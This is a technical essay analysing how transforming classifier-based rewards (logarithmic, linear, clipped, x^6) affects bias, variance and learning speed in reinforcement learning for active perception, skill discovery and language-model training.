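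The choice of transformation can also affect $d$. When Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with different rewards, the classifier's errors had smaller bias and variance under the clipped linear reward, which replaces negative values of the linear reward with zero. A better reward leads to more informative glimpses and therefore a better classifier. A calculation that holds the distribution of $d$ fixed omits this effect.

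Skill discovery gives a clear reason to doubt that errors have zero mean. The agent gets a random skill label and tries to behave so that a discriminator can identify the label. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that the discriminator has no training data for a state the agent has just discovered, so its predictions there are likely to be poor and the reward low. If only one of 128 skills reaches the new state, the oracle probability of that skill is 1. A discriminator that assigns every skill equal probability outputs 1/128, an error of −0.99. After the prior term is subtracted, both the linear and the log reward are zero, the same as for a state that every skill reaches equally often. Changing $g$ can't correct this, because the discriminator's output is identical in the two cases.

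Strouse and colleagues call the result pessimistic exploration, in which the agent learns to avoid new states because the discriminator hasn't been trained on them yet. To fix this, they train several discriminators and add a bonus where the discriminators disagree, which gives the agent information that a single probability doesn't contain.

Forecasting theory gives another reason why the linear reward may be biased. A scoring rule grades a forecaster on the probability she gave to what happened. It is proper if she maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that using the probability itself as the score is improper, while using its logarithm is proper.

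Suppose the glimpses show an upper loop that belongs to an 8 with probability 0.6 and to a 9 with probability 0.4. A classifier that reports these probabilities receives an average linear reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An overconfident classifier that reports 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is 0.06 too high. Its errors on the two digits, 0.3 and −0.3, would cancel if weighted equally, but the 8 occurs more often.

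The average log reward falls from −0.67 to −0.98 when the classifier is overconfident. For a given view, any error in the classifier's probabilities lowers the log reward averaged over the possible labels, weighted by how often each occurs. This is why Strouse and colleagues can treat the log reward as a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise. The linear reward gives no such bound, because its bias can be positive or negative.

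The linear reward doesn't train the classifier to be overconfident, because in the system of Li and colleagues only the policy trains on that reward. The classifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, and with enough data this loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Although each example has a single definite label, the labels over many similar views occur in the oracle's proportions, which weakens Li and colleagues' objection that this loss treats every label as certain. The risk is that the policy will seek out views on which an imperfectly trained classifier is overconfident.

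### The bias that clipping adds

The clipped linear reward for the digit reader is $\max(q - 0.1,\, 0)$, where 0.1 is the prior probability of each digit. Li and colleagues reason that the digit caused what the agent saw, so the oracle should usually give that digit at least its prior probability, and an estimate below 0.1 is probably an error. Exceptions include a badly written 9 whose visible part looks just like an 8.

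Clipping reduces variance but introduces bias. Suppose the glimpses contain no information, so that $p = 0.1$ and the intended reward is zero. If the classifier outputs 0.05 or 0.15 equally often, the unclipped linear reward is −0.05 or 0.05, with a mean of zero. The clipped reward is 0 or 0.05, with a mean of 0.025 and a variance of 0.000625, a quarter of the unclipped variance. Clipping therefore halves the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

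The Taylor formula misses this bias because the clipped function has a corner at exactly 0.1, where it has no single slope. The bias arises because clipping removes the errors that make a reward too low and keeps those that make it too high.

Statisticians who add random noise to published figures to protect people's privacy have the same problem when a count comes out negative. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019) notes that replacing negative estimates with zero reduces the variance but introduces a systematic positive bias. For Laplace noise, a standard choice in this field, *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that any method of making the results non-negative gives biased estimates for some true values. This is easiest to see when the true value is zero, because non-negative numbers can average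 zero only if they are all zero.

In the digit example, the bias shrinks as $p$ rises. At $p = 0.12$ the clipped reward is 0 or 0.07, so it averages 0.035 instead of the intended 0.02. The bias is zero from $p = 0.15$ upwards, because the classifier's output is then never below 0.1. Clipping therefore halves the difference in average reward between a trajectory at 0.10 and one at 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.025, and an untrained agent has to find these small improvements above chance first.

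The bias also grows with the size of the errors, which can reverse the order of two behaviours. If a useless view has $p = 0.1$ and the classifier reports 0 or 0.2 equally often, the clipped reward averages 0.05. A slightly useful view on which the classifier always reports the correct 0.14 gets only 0.04. So clipping can favour views on which the classifier is erratic, whereas the logarithm favours views on which it is steady. Favouring erratic views might help during exploration by giving the agent some reason to visit places the classifier hasn't learned yet, but the agent would gain nothing from returning to views that stay uninformative.

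Clipping the log reward has a larger effect. With $p = 0.1$ and errors of 0.05, the unclipped log reward, measured from its prior term, averages −0.144. Setting negative values to zero leaves 0 or 0.405, which average 0.203. The variance drops from 0.302 to 0.041, but the bias becomes positive and larger in magnitude.

Strouse and colleagues used this clipping and found it generally helpful. They first justified it as giving a tighter lower bound on their objective, but later withdrew that argument and now describe the method as a heuristic. Clipping the average reward would tighten the bound, but clipping each reward before averaging, as they did, does not. In the example, clipping the average of −0.144 gives zero, the correct value, while averaging the clipped rewards gives 0.203.

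The same form of reward appears in language-model training. *RLPR* (2025) takes the probability of a reference answer after the model has reasoned, subtracts its probability without reasoning, and clips the difference to between 0 and 1. If reasoning does not change this probability on average but the probability varies between attempts, the clipped reward is also positive on average.

The designer can trade bias against variance by moving the floor. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) analyses this choice for clipped gradients, where a looser limit lowers the bias and raises the variance. Lowering the floor has the same effect on the digit reader's rewards. At $p = 0.1$ with errors of 0.05, a floor at 0.10 gives a bias of 0.025 and a variance of 0.0006. A floor at 0.08 gives a bias of 0.015 and a variance of 0.0012. A floor at 0.05 has no effect, so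 the bias is zero and the variance returns to 0.0025.

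## Checking how much information a transformation passes on

A reward that is always zero has no variance, but no agent can learn from it. Li and colleagues therefore also want a transformation to transmit information, which they describe as letting the agent maximise mutual information efficiently. They don't say how to measure this. A designer can test it by checking whether $g$ keeps outcomes in the right order, how far apart it places the outcomes the policy currently produces, and whether it changes which policy has the best average.

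### Order and spread

The logarithm, the identity and $x^6$ all keep single outcomes in order, so this test can't help a designer choose between them. They differ in how far apart they place the outcomes. The table splits an improvement in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 into four equal steps and gives each step's share of the total rise in reward.

| Reward | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
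|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 50% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| Linear | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| $x^6$ | 0.1% | 2.8% | 19% | 78% |

With $x^6$, raising the probability from chance to 0.5 produces only 3 per cent of the rise in reward. Most of an untrained digit reader's probabilities fall in that range, so its trajectories all receive nearly the same reward. Li and colleagues attribute the poor training results of $x^6$ to this compression. A larger step size would restore the differences at the low end, but it would be far too large once the agent's probabilities reached 0.7.

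A reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise loses information in another way. It depends on the other digits' probabilities as well as the correct digit's, so it isn't a transformation of the correct digit's probability. If the correct digit has probability 0.3, the reward is 1 when the other nine digits share the rest evenly and 0 when one of them has 0.4.

Suppose one view leaves two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, another leaves them with 0.9 and 0.1, and the classifier reports these probabilities correctly. Over many images, the right-or-wrong reward averages 0.6 for the first view and 0.9 for the second. The linear reward averages 0.52 and 0.82, so the gap is 0.30 for both rewards. But the variances for the two views add up to 0.33 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.067 with the linear one, so an agent needs about five times as many samples to detect the gap with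 the right-or-wrong reward.

This loss doesn't always show in training. When Li and colleagues gave the digit reader a fixed, fully trained classifier, the right-or-wrong, logarithmic and clipped linear rewards all worked about equally well. They conclude that the linear reward transmits information as well as the logarithm does. But the test may not be very sensitive, since the right-or-wrong reward did about as well even though it discards confidence.

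### Reward variance and learning speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the spread of rewards to the speed of learning. It measures spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards over the answers a policy gives to one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. The reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, because answers the policy never gives don't affect it.

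The link to learning is easiest to see in the simple softmax policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, where each output's logit grows at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$. These rates are the components of the gradient, so its squared length is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2 = \operatorname{Var}[r]$$

because a probability is never larger than 1. The gradient therefore can't be longer than the standard deviation of the rewards.

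Razin and colleagues prove a related limit for language models in general. The time it takes for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least

$$\frac{C}{\bigl(\overline{\operatorname{Var}}\bigr)^{1/3}}$$

where $\overline{\operatorname{Var}}$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the maximum answer length, how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs, and any penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The limit holds for the intended reward as well as the observed one. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, since the gradient could grow quickly. They show that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small too.

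An eightfold drop in variance thus doubles the minimum time. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so high reward variance permits fast learning but doesn't guarantee it.

This explains why a more accurate reward model can make a policy learn more slowly. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, so it doesn't measure how far apart their rewards are. Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all likely answers, which makes learning arbitrarily slow. A second model gives a high reward to one good answer and low rewards, in the wrong order, to all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2 per cent of the pairs correctly, yet the policy improves quickly unless it very rarely produces the good answer at the start.

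A larger step size would help if the first model had merely compressed all its rewards, but not if most of its reward range came from an answer that the policy almost never gives. Such a model could train one policy slowly and another quickly. The $x^6$ reward has the same property, because most of its range lies above a probability of 0.7, where only a trained agent can use it.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a REINFORCE-style algorithm. They used scores from a reward model called ArmoRM as the intended reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM and made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. For any one prompt this is an increasing transformation, so the sixth model still ranked every pair of answers correctly.

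They then rescaled each model's rewards to have a variance of 1 across all prompts and answers combined. The reward variance is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. It was 0.11 for the sixth model, between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained ones, and 0.26 for ArmoRM.

The sixth model raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than less accurate models did, although the five trained models ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models worked better than ArmoRM itself. Accuracy mattered more later, because with a less accurate model the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

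After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the ArmoRM score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the ArmoRM score. These figures come from at most seven rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Four repetitions used a smaller language model, and some of them made other changes too. In these, reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the rise in the intended score, but 0.66 to 0.94 with the training reward.

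Their experiments with publicly available reward models suggest a reason for the difference. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried. On Pythia-1B, using it raised the training reward by 0.47 but the ArmoRM score by only 0.11. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had a lower reward variance (0.41 against 0.55) but ranked more of the policy's answer pairs correctly (70 per cent against 64). Using it raised the training reward by 0.32 and the ArmoRM score by 0.18, so part of RM-Gemma-2B's higher variance was evidently error.

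### Separating useful variance from noise

If the noise averages zero for each outcome and every rating draws it afresh, the variance of the observed reward has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \operatorname{Var}[r^*] + \mathbb{E}[\text{noise variance}]$$

Only the first part helps the agent. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two patches worth 0.6 and 0.5. The first part is then 0.0025. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01, which makes the reward variance five times as large. Timor and colleagues proved that zero-mean noise doesn't change the expected gradient, but the noise does make each estimate of the gradient less reliable.

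Razin and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards that are a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, and they warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates. *ReDit* (2025) nevertheless uses their results to argue that adding random noise to discrete rewards speeds up learning by increasing reward variance. The added noise increases only the second part, so the theorem doesn't support this argument, and any practical benefit must have another cause.

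*MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the opposite direction. For plain REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The bound also applies only when the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, and improvement is measured in that reward. It would fail if a coin flip decided every reward, because the variance would be 0.25 but the expected improvement would be zero.

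Scaling up all rewards also raises their variance, but it magnifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change their results.

A designer can estimate the useful part of the reward's variance by rating the same outcomes twice. If the errors are independent and average zero, the covariance between the two sets of ratings equals the variance of the intended reward. A fixed reward model returns the same number both times, so the designer needs trusted scores to compare it with. The covariance between the transformed reward and the trusted scores then measures how much of the spread follows real differences between outcomes.

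### When averaging changes the best policy

As the earlier comparison showed, the logarithm can change which of two policies is best, even without noise. This can amount to changing the goal. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and a perfect classifier. Policy A always narrows the labels down to two. Policy B identifies the label half the time and provides no information about it otherwise.

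Policy A always reaches a probability of 0.5, so its average log-probability is −0.69. Policy B reaches 1.0 in half of cases and 0.1 in the other half, so its average log-probability is −1.15. An agent trained on the log reward will therefore favour A. The average probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so an agent trained on the linear reward will favour B.

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on what the designer wants the intended reward to reflect. If the agent must name the label immediately, it is correct 55 per cent of the time with B and only 50 per cent with A. If someone can ask further yes-or-no questions, one more is needed after A and an average of 1.7 after B.

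Li and colleagues want every $g$ to lead to maximum mutual information, but the example shows that an increasing $g$ doesn't guarantee this. The conflict disappears if some policy can always identify the label with certainty, because a probability of 1 gives any increasing $g$ its highest value.

### What the logarithmic and linear rewards measure

Li and colleagues derive both rewards from measures of how strongly the label $y$ and the trajectory $\tau$ depend on each other. Each measure starts from the ratio

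$$x = \frac{p(y,\tau)}{p(y)\,p(\tau)} = \frac{p(y\mid\tau)}{p(y)}$$

which is how many times more probable the label has become after the trajectory. If the two are independent, $x$ is always 1. An f-divergence is the average of $f(x)$ over independently drawn labels and trajectories, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$.

Multiplying by $x$ turns an average over independent pairs into an average over the pairs that actually occur. With $f(x) = x\ln x$, the result is therefore the average of $\ln x$ over actual pairs:

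$$I(y;\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\ln p(y\mid\tau) - \ln p(y)]$$

This is Shannon's mutual information, and the expression inside the average is the log reward.

The linear reward comes from the χ² divergence, with $f(x) = (x-1)^2 = x^2 - 2x + 1$. Over independent pairs, $x$ averages 1, and $x^2$ has the same average as $x$ over actual pairs. Adding the terms gives

$$I_{\chi^2}(y;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(y\mid\tau)}{p(y)}\right] - 1$$

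With $n$ equally likely labels, $p(y) = 1/n$, so the χ² information is $n$ times the average of the linear reward, $p(y\mid\tau) - 1/n$. In the ten-label example, A has the higher Shannon information (1.61 against 1.15, maximum 2.30), and B has the higher χ² information (4.5 against 4.0, maximum 9).

If some labels are more common than others, the plain linear reward no longer matches the χ² measure. Under the χ² formula, identifying a label with certainty earns 19 if its prior probability is 0.05, but only 1 if it is 0.5. The linear rewards are 0.95 and 0.5. Li and colleagues list five alternative divergences. The squared Hellinger divergence, for example, gives a reward that varies with $-1/\sqrt{p}$, which is even steeper near zero than the logarithm. They leave open how to choose among them.

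The difference between the Shannon and χ² measures affects one of Li and colleagues' tasks. Their skill-discovery environment has 128 skill labels, but the agent can reach only 103 states and the discriminator sees only its final state, so some labels must share a state. If each label always leads to one particular state and $n$ labels share a state, a perfect discriminator gives each of those labels a probability of $1/n$, and their probabilities add up to 1 for any $n$. The average linear reward therefore depends only on how many states the agent uses.

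Suppose the agent uses all 103 states, which leaves 25 surplus labels. Spreading them over 25 different states gives the same average linear reward as sending them all to one state, but a higher log reward. Li and colleagues count learned skills by raising 2 to the power of the average log reward in bits. By this count, the agent has learned about 98 skills if the surplus labels are spread out and about 66 if they all go to one state.

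### Where the trade-off with noise comes from

Li and colleagues describe the linear reward as a compromise between transmitting information and moderating noise. Their Taylor expansion can be used to work out where these two aims conflict, though they don't do this. If two trajectories have intended probabilities $p$ and $p + \Delta$, and the classifier's error is $d$, then to first order their rewards differ by $g'(p)\Delta$ and the error in the reward is $g'(p)d$. The ratio of the difference to the error is $\Delta/d$, which doesn't depend on $g$.

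For example, suppose $p$ is 0.5, the improvement in $p$ is 0.01, and the classifier's output is 0.05 too high half the time and 0.05 too low the other half. The standard deviation of the noise is then 5.07 times the improvement in the log reward, 5.00 times the improvement in the linear reward and 4.91 times the improvement in $x^6$. The ratios are nearly equal, although the improvement in the log reward is ten times the improvement in $x^6$.

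So for small errors, no smooth transformation makes it much easier to tell two similar trajectories apart. The curvature starts to matter when $d\,g''(p)/g'(p)$ is no longer small. This ratio has size $d/p$ for the logarithm and $5d/p$ for $x^6$, so the approximation fails sooner for $x^6$. Beyond that point, the transformation also adds the second-order bias calculated earlier.

The other effect of $g$ is to weight some probabilities more heavily than others. An update combines many trajectories, and the slope $g'(p)$ determines how much each one contributes. Suppose the same change in the parameters would improve trajectories at several values of $p$. If the possible improvement at $p$ is $\Delta(p)$ and the classifier's error there has variance $\sigma^2(p)$, the combined signal is clearest when

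$$g'(p) \propto \frac{\Delta(p)}{\sigma^2(p)}$$

The table applies this to a batch in which half the trajectories are near 0.1 and half are near 0.8. In each half, the possible improvement equals the standard deviation of the error. The last three columns show how many samples are needed, relative to the best weighting.

| Improvement and error at 0.1 | Improvement and error at 0.8 | Logarithm | Linear | $x^6$ |
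|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |

The linear reward is best when the sizes of improvements and errors don't depend on $p$, and the logarithm is best when both are proportional to $p$. The $x^6$ reward needs twice as many samples in both cases because it gives almost no weight to the weaker half of the batch. Li and colleagues' measurements of the classifier's error combine all values of $p$, so they don't show which case better describes the digit reader. A designer can find out by measuring the errors separately at low and high probabilities.

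The rule is less useful when different trajectories require different changes to the parameters, because noise from one group then interferes less with learning from another. It also doesn't identify which policy is best on average, which the designer has to determine first if certainty is impossible.

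## Testing transformations on a discriminator that learns with the policy

If the logarithm magnifies a classifier's errors at the low probabilities where an untrained agent gets most of its rewards, an agent trained on the linear reward should learn faster. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three tasks in which the discriminator and the policy learn together. The clipped linear reward matched or beat every alternative on all three, though it is harder to establish that lower noise was the reason.

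### How the discriminator and the policy hold each other back

In the digit reader's feedback loop, an untrained policy gives the classifier few useful glimpses, and the classifier's poor rewards keep the policy from finding the digit. In skill discovery, the loop starts because the random skill label barely affects the agent's behaviour at first, so the discriminator receives the same behaviour under many labels. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) calls this a "dead loop", since the discriminator cannot tell the skills apart and its uninformative rewards don't push the policy to make its behaviours differ.

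Chance usually breaks the loop eventually, but engineers often speed this up by training in stages. *Active Vision for Embodied Agents Using Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2024) describes a simulated robot that has to report whether a given object is on a table. It trained first on scenes with one visible object, then on scenes with two, then on scenes where one object hid another, and finally on a mixture. The four stages took 2.6 million episodes and about four days on one graphics processor. A reward that worked without such a curriculum would spare the designer from inventing one for every task.

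### Three tasks, three runs each

| Task | Labels | What the agent does | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 10 | Takes up to 18 glimpses of a cluttered image and names the digit | REINFORCE |
| Skill discovery | 128 | Walks through four rooms for 20 steps and tries to end in a place that identifies its label | Q(λ), a form of Q-learning |
| Object counting | 7 | Circles a table in steps of 30 degrees and counts the objects of one kind | PPO |

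Li and colleagues used two versions of the digit-recognition reader, one that always makes eighteen moves and one that decides when to stop. The counting robot also decides when to stop, after at most six moves. It often needs to move before it can answer, because in 80 per cent of its scenes a larger object hides one of the objects it has to count.

The experiments compared the right-or-wrong reward, the clipped logarithmic reward and the clipped linear reward, with three random seeds per setting. The clipped linear reward gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy on both versions of digit recognition and on object counting. On skill discovery, it beat the other two by a wide margin. In the counting examples shown, the robot trained on the right-or-wrong reward guessed without moving, and the one trained on the clipped logarithmic reward stopped too early.

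Agents trained on the linear reward did better even on measures based on the other rewards. They were more accurate than agents trained on the right-or-wrong reward, even though accuracy is the average of that reward. They also scored higher than agents trained on the clipped log reward on the skill count, which is calculated from the average log reward. The linear reward therefore did better because it was easier to learn from, not because it was closer to what was measured.

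Three runs is a small sample, however. If results are roughly normally distributed across runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 sample standard deviations to each side, whereas the bands around the published curves extend only one. The wide margin on skill discovery is therefore better evidence than the smaller differences elsewhere.

The object-counting result also depends on the baseline, because the main comparison used a clipped log reward. Clipping lowered the log reward's accuracy on this task by about 3.5 per cent, so it may account for part of the linear reward's lead.

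### Replacing the learning classifier with a trained one

To measure how much the noise harms training, Li and colleagues trained a digit reader to convergence and froze its classifier. They then trained new policies with rewards from the frozen classifier and compared them with policies rewarded by a classifier that was still learning. If the frozen classifier is close to the oracle discriminator, the gap between the two training curves shows how much the learning classifier's errors harm the policy.

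They call this "reward hacking". The term normally means that an agent earns high rewards without doing what its designer intended, which isn't what happens here. "Substitution test" is a clearer name.

The three rewards performed about equally well with the frozen classifier. With the learning classifier, the right-or-wrong and logarithmic rewards led to slower learning and lower accuracy, while the clipped linear reward's curve stayed much closer to its curve with the frozen classifier. Li and colleagues conclude that the linear reward does better because it reduces the impact of noise.

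The test rules out some other explanations. If the linear reward were a better objective for reading digits, or if its scale suited the learning rate, it should also have done better with the frozen classifier. But freezing the classifier removes more than its errors, so the test can't isolate the effect of those errors.

It also keeps the rewards from changing. A learning classifier may give a useful view a probability of 0.1 early in training and 0.3 later. This raises the log reward by 1.10, nearly half of its range from 0 to 2.30, but the linear reward by 0.2, less than a quarter of its range from 0 to 0.9. The agent's baseline, which predicts the reward from past experience, then has a larger change to track with the logarithm. So the logarithm could do worse because its rewards drift, even if the classifier's errors at any one moment did little harm.

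Freezing the classifier also removes the feedback loop, because the policy can no longer affect its own rewards. The frozen classifier has already learned from a competent policy's glimpses, so it can steer a new policy towards places that the earlier one found useful, which a classifier that is still learning cannot do at the start.

Two further experiments could separate these effects:

- Add random errors of the measured size to the frozen classifier's probabilities. The rewards are then noisy, but they don't drift or respond to the policy.
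- Save copies of the classifier throughout one training run, then use them in the same order to reward a second policy. The errors and the drift remain, but the second policy can't influence them.

If the logarithm performed worse in the experiment with added errors, noise alone could explain its weakness. If it performed worse only in ordinary training, the feedback loop would be the more likely cause. Li and colleagues report neither experiment.

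The test is informative as it stands for a designer who trains a classifier alongside the policy, because she faces noise, drift and feedback together. Distinguishing between these effects matters more for a designer with a fixed reward model. That model makes errors, but its parameters don't change and don't depend on the policy, so a transformation's advantage wouldn't carry over if it came from reducing drift.

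### Which shapes worked

Li and colleagues also trained the eighteen-move digit reader with several other increasing functions, clipping each at the prior probability of 0.1. The linear function did best, and functions with a similar shape generally did well. The logarithm and $x^6$ did worse. This fits their explanation that the logarithm moderates noise badly and $x^6$ transmits too little information. But the comparison covers only one network on one task. Both functions that did worse are also strongly curved, so the results would fit any explanation in which strong curvature is harmful.

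One such explanation is the learning rate. In plain REINFORCE, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the step size by that constant. The transformations have different slopes, so the same small improvement in probability changes the reward by different amounts. At a probability of 0.1, the slope is 10 for the logarithm, 1 for the linear reward and 0.00006 for $x^6$. As the probability approaches 1, the logarithm's slope falls to 1 while that of $x^6$ rises to 6. All the digit readers used the same learning rate, 0.0003, which may have suited some transformations better than others.

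The digit readers used Adam, which reduces this problem because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels a constant factor in the reward for any parameter that only the policy gradient changes. It can't cancel a slope that differs between trajectories in one batch. If the policy and the classifier share parameters, larger rewards also still give the policy gradient more influence over the shared parameters.

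The substitution test is evidence against scale being the whole explanation, since the log reward was just as large with the frozen classifier and did no worse. Scale could still interact with noise, because large steps may be damaging only when the rewards are inaccurate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each reward would settle this.

Scale is a less plausible explanation in skill discovery, where the linear reward had its largest advantage. Li and colleagues followed the setup of Strouse and colleagues, which stores Q-values in a table and updates them with ordinary gradient steps. Each step moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards a sum of rewards and later Q-values. If all Q-values start at zero, multiplying every reward by five multiplies every Q-value by five, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

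Li and colleagues attribute the wide margin on this task to its 128 labels, which make the log reward noisier. But the tasks also differ in learning algorithm and in how much exploration they need. A cleaner test would vary only the number of labels.

### What clipping contributed

Clipping biases the rewards of uninformative trajectories but reduces their variance. Li and colleagues measured its effect on both rewards by training with and without clipping.

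| Task | Effect of clipping the linear reward | Effect of clipping the log reward |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | About 1 to 1.5% higher accuracy | Almost none |
| Skill discovery | About 23 more skills | About 1.5 more skills |
| Object counting | Almost none | About 3.5% lower accuracy |

The paper presents these results as consistent with its noise analysis, but the skill-discovery figures are hard to reconcile with it. With 128 labels the prior probability is 0.0078, so the unclipped linear reward lies between −0.0078 and 0.9922. Clipping at zero therefore changes any reward by at most 0.0078, less than 1 per cent of the range, and removes almost no variance. The log reward has no lower limit. When the discriminator reports a probability of 0.0001, the log reward is −4.36 before clipping and 0 afterwards. If clipping worked mainly by reducing variance, it should have helped the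 log reward far more than the linear one, but the opposite happened.

A possible reason is that Q-learning responds to the order of the values, however small the differences between them. For a skill label that has no place of its own yet, the rewards may all be close to zero. The difference between a reward of −0.005 in one place and 0 in another can then decide where the agent goes, and clipping makes the two equal. In that case clipping would help by changing how the agent explores. The difference of 23 skills also comes from only three runs per setting, and results from other experiments in the same environment have varied a good deal between runs.

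### DISDAIN, a bonus for disagreement

Strouse and colleagues had addressed the same problem in 2021 with DISDAIN, which adds to the log reward a bonus for disagreement between discriminators. A low log reward can mean that several labels lead to the same place, in which case the policy should change, or that the place is new, in which case the discriminator needs more data.

The bonus separates the two cases by means of entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are equally probable. With $N$ discriminators $q_1, \dots, q_N$, it is

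$$H\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i)$$

Suppose we have two discriminators and two labels. In a familiar place that both labels lead to, each discriminator gives both labels a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each separate prediction all have an entropy of 0.69, so the bonus is zero. In a new place, one discriminator gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is still 0.5 for each label, with an entropy of 0.69, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, so the bonus is 0.37. Strouse and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 10 in the four rooms, which would make it 3.7 here, compared with a maximum log reward of 4.85 for 128 labels.

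Each discriminator begins with its own random parameters, because discriminators that started out identical and trained on the same data would never disagree. As the agent keeps visiting a place, the discriminators' predictions converge and the bonus disappears.

Without the DISDAIN bonus, agents in the four rooms learned fewer than 30 skills and hardly left the first room. With it they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. Training two discriminators without the bonus helped only a little. Across 57 Atari games, the bonus increased the number of skills learned in 52, and by more than five in 18 of those.

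Li and colleagues found that agents trained on the clipped linear reward, with a single discriminator and no bonus, learned almost as many skills in the four rooms as agents trained with DISDAIN. Both groups reached every room, while agents trained on the clipped log reward mostly stayed in the first one.

An experiment by Strouse and colleagues suggests why such different methods perform alike. They also tried a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ending in a place where the agent had ended $n$ times before. This bonus doesn't depend on the discriminator's errors, yet it worked about as well as DISDAIN in the four rooms. The main obstacle there seems to be getting the agent out of the first room, and any reward that does this will work well.

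The linear reward can draw the agent to newer places because an erratic discriminator lowers it less than it lowers the log reward. Suppose four labels share a familiar place, where the discriminator reliably gives each a probability of 0.25. In a newer place, it gives the agent's label 0.01 on half of the visits and 0.60 on the other half. After subtracting the prior of 1/128, the linear reward averages 0.24 in the familiar place and 0.30 in the newer one, so the agent moves. The log reward averages 3.47 in the familiar place and 2.29 in the newer one, so the agent stays. Clipping changes none of these numbers, because every probability is above 1/128. This explanation is therefore incomplete, since the linear reward needed clipping to do as well as it did.

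The example also shows where the two methods should differ. DISDAIN gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that its discriminators disagree about, even if it has never received any other reward there under its current label. The linear reward only makes the agent more likely to return to a place where it has sometimes received a high reward. The bonus may matter more in a larger environment, where rewarding places are harder to reach by chance. Li and colleagues compared the two methods only in the four rooms, where the agent can reach 103 places.

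They may also differ in reliability. Strouse and colleagues report that both bonuses slow learning and make it more variable, and their plotted averages for the four rooms cover the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Three runs could easily be too few to show a difference in reliability.

DISDAIN is the more complicated method. It needs additional discriminators, a separate set of Q-values for the bonus, and a bonus weight, which was 10 in the four rooms and 180 on Atari. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out another weakness. The bonus for a place shrinks as the discriminators learn about it, so the first skill to arrive can leave no bonus for the others. The linear reward has no such bonus and adds no parameters.

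### Later work

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the comparison between the clipped linear and logarithmic rewards in skill discovery. Li's thesis presents the same experiments, so it adds no separate evidence. Results from language models, covered in the next section, partly contradict the findings from these experiments.

The closest later work on active perception kept the logarithm in the reward. *APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to identify objects by touch and placed its classification experiments in the family that Li and colleagues had defined. The agent makes a prediction at every step and receives the negative prediction loss as its reward. For classification, the loss can be cross-entropy, which makes the reward the log-probability of the correct label. Schneider and colleagues report high accuracy.

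The logarithm may be easier to use in their method because of how the algorithm handles stored experience, from which it partly learns. Whenever it reuses an old step, it recalculates the reward with the current predictor, so the step doesn't keep a reward based on the predictor's early errors. The predictor's current errors still affect the reward, and a designer could recalculate rewards this way with any transformation.

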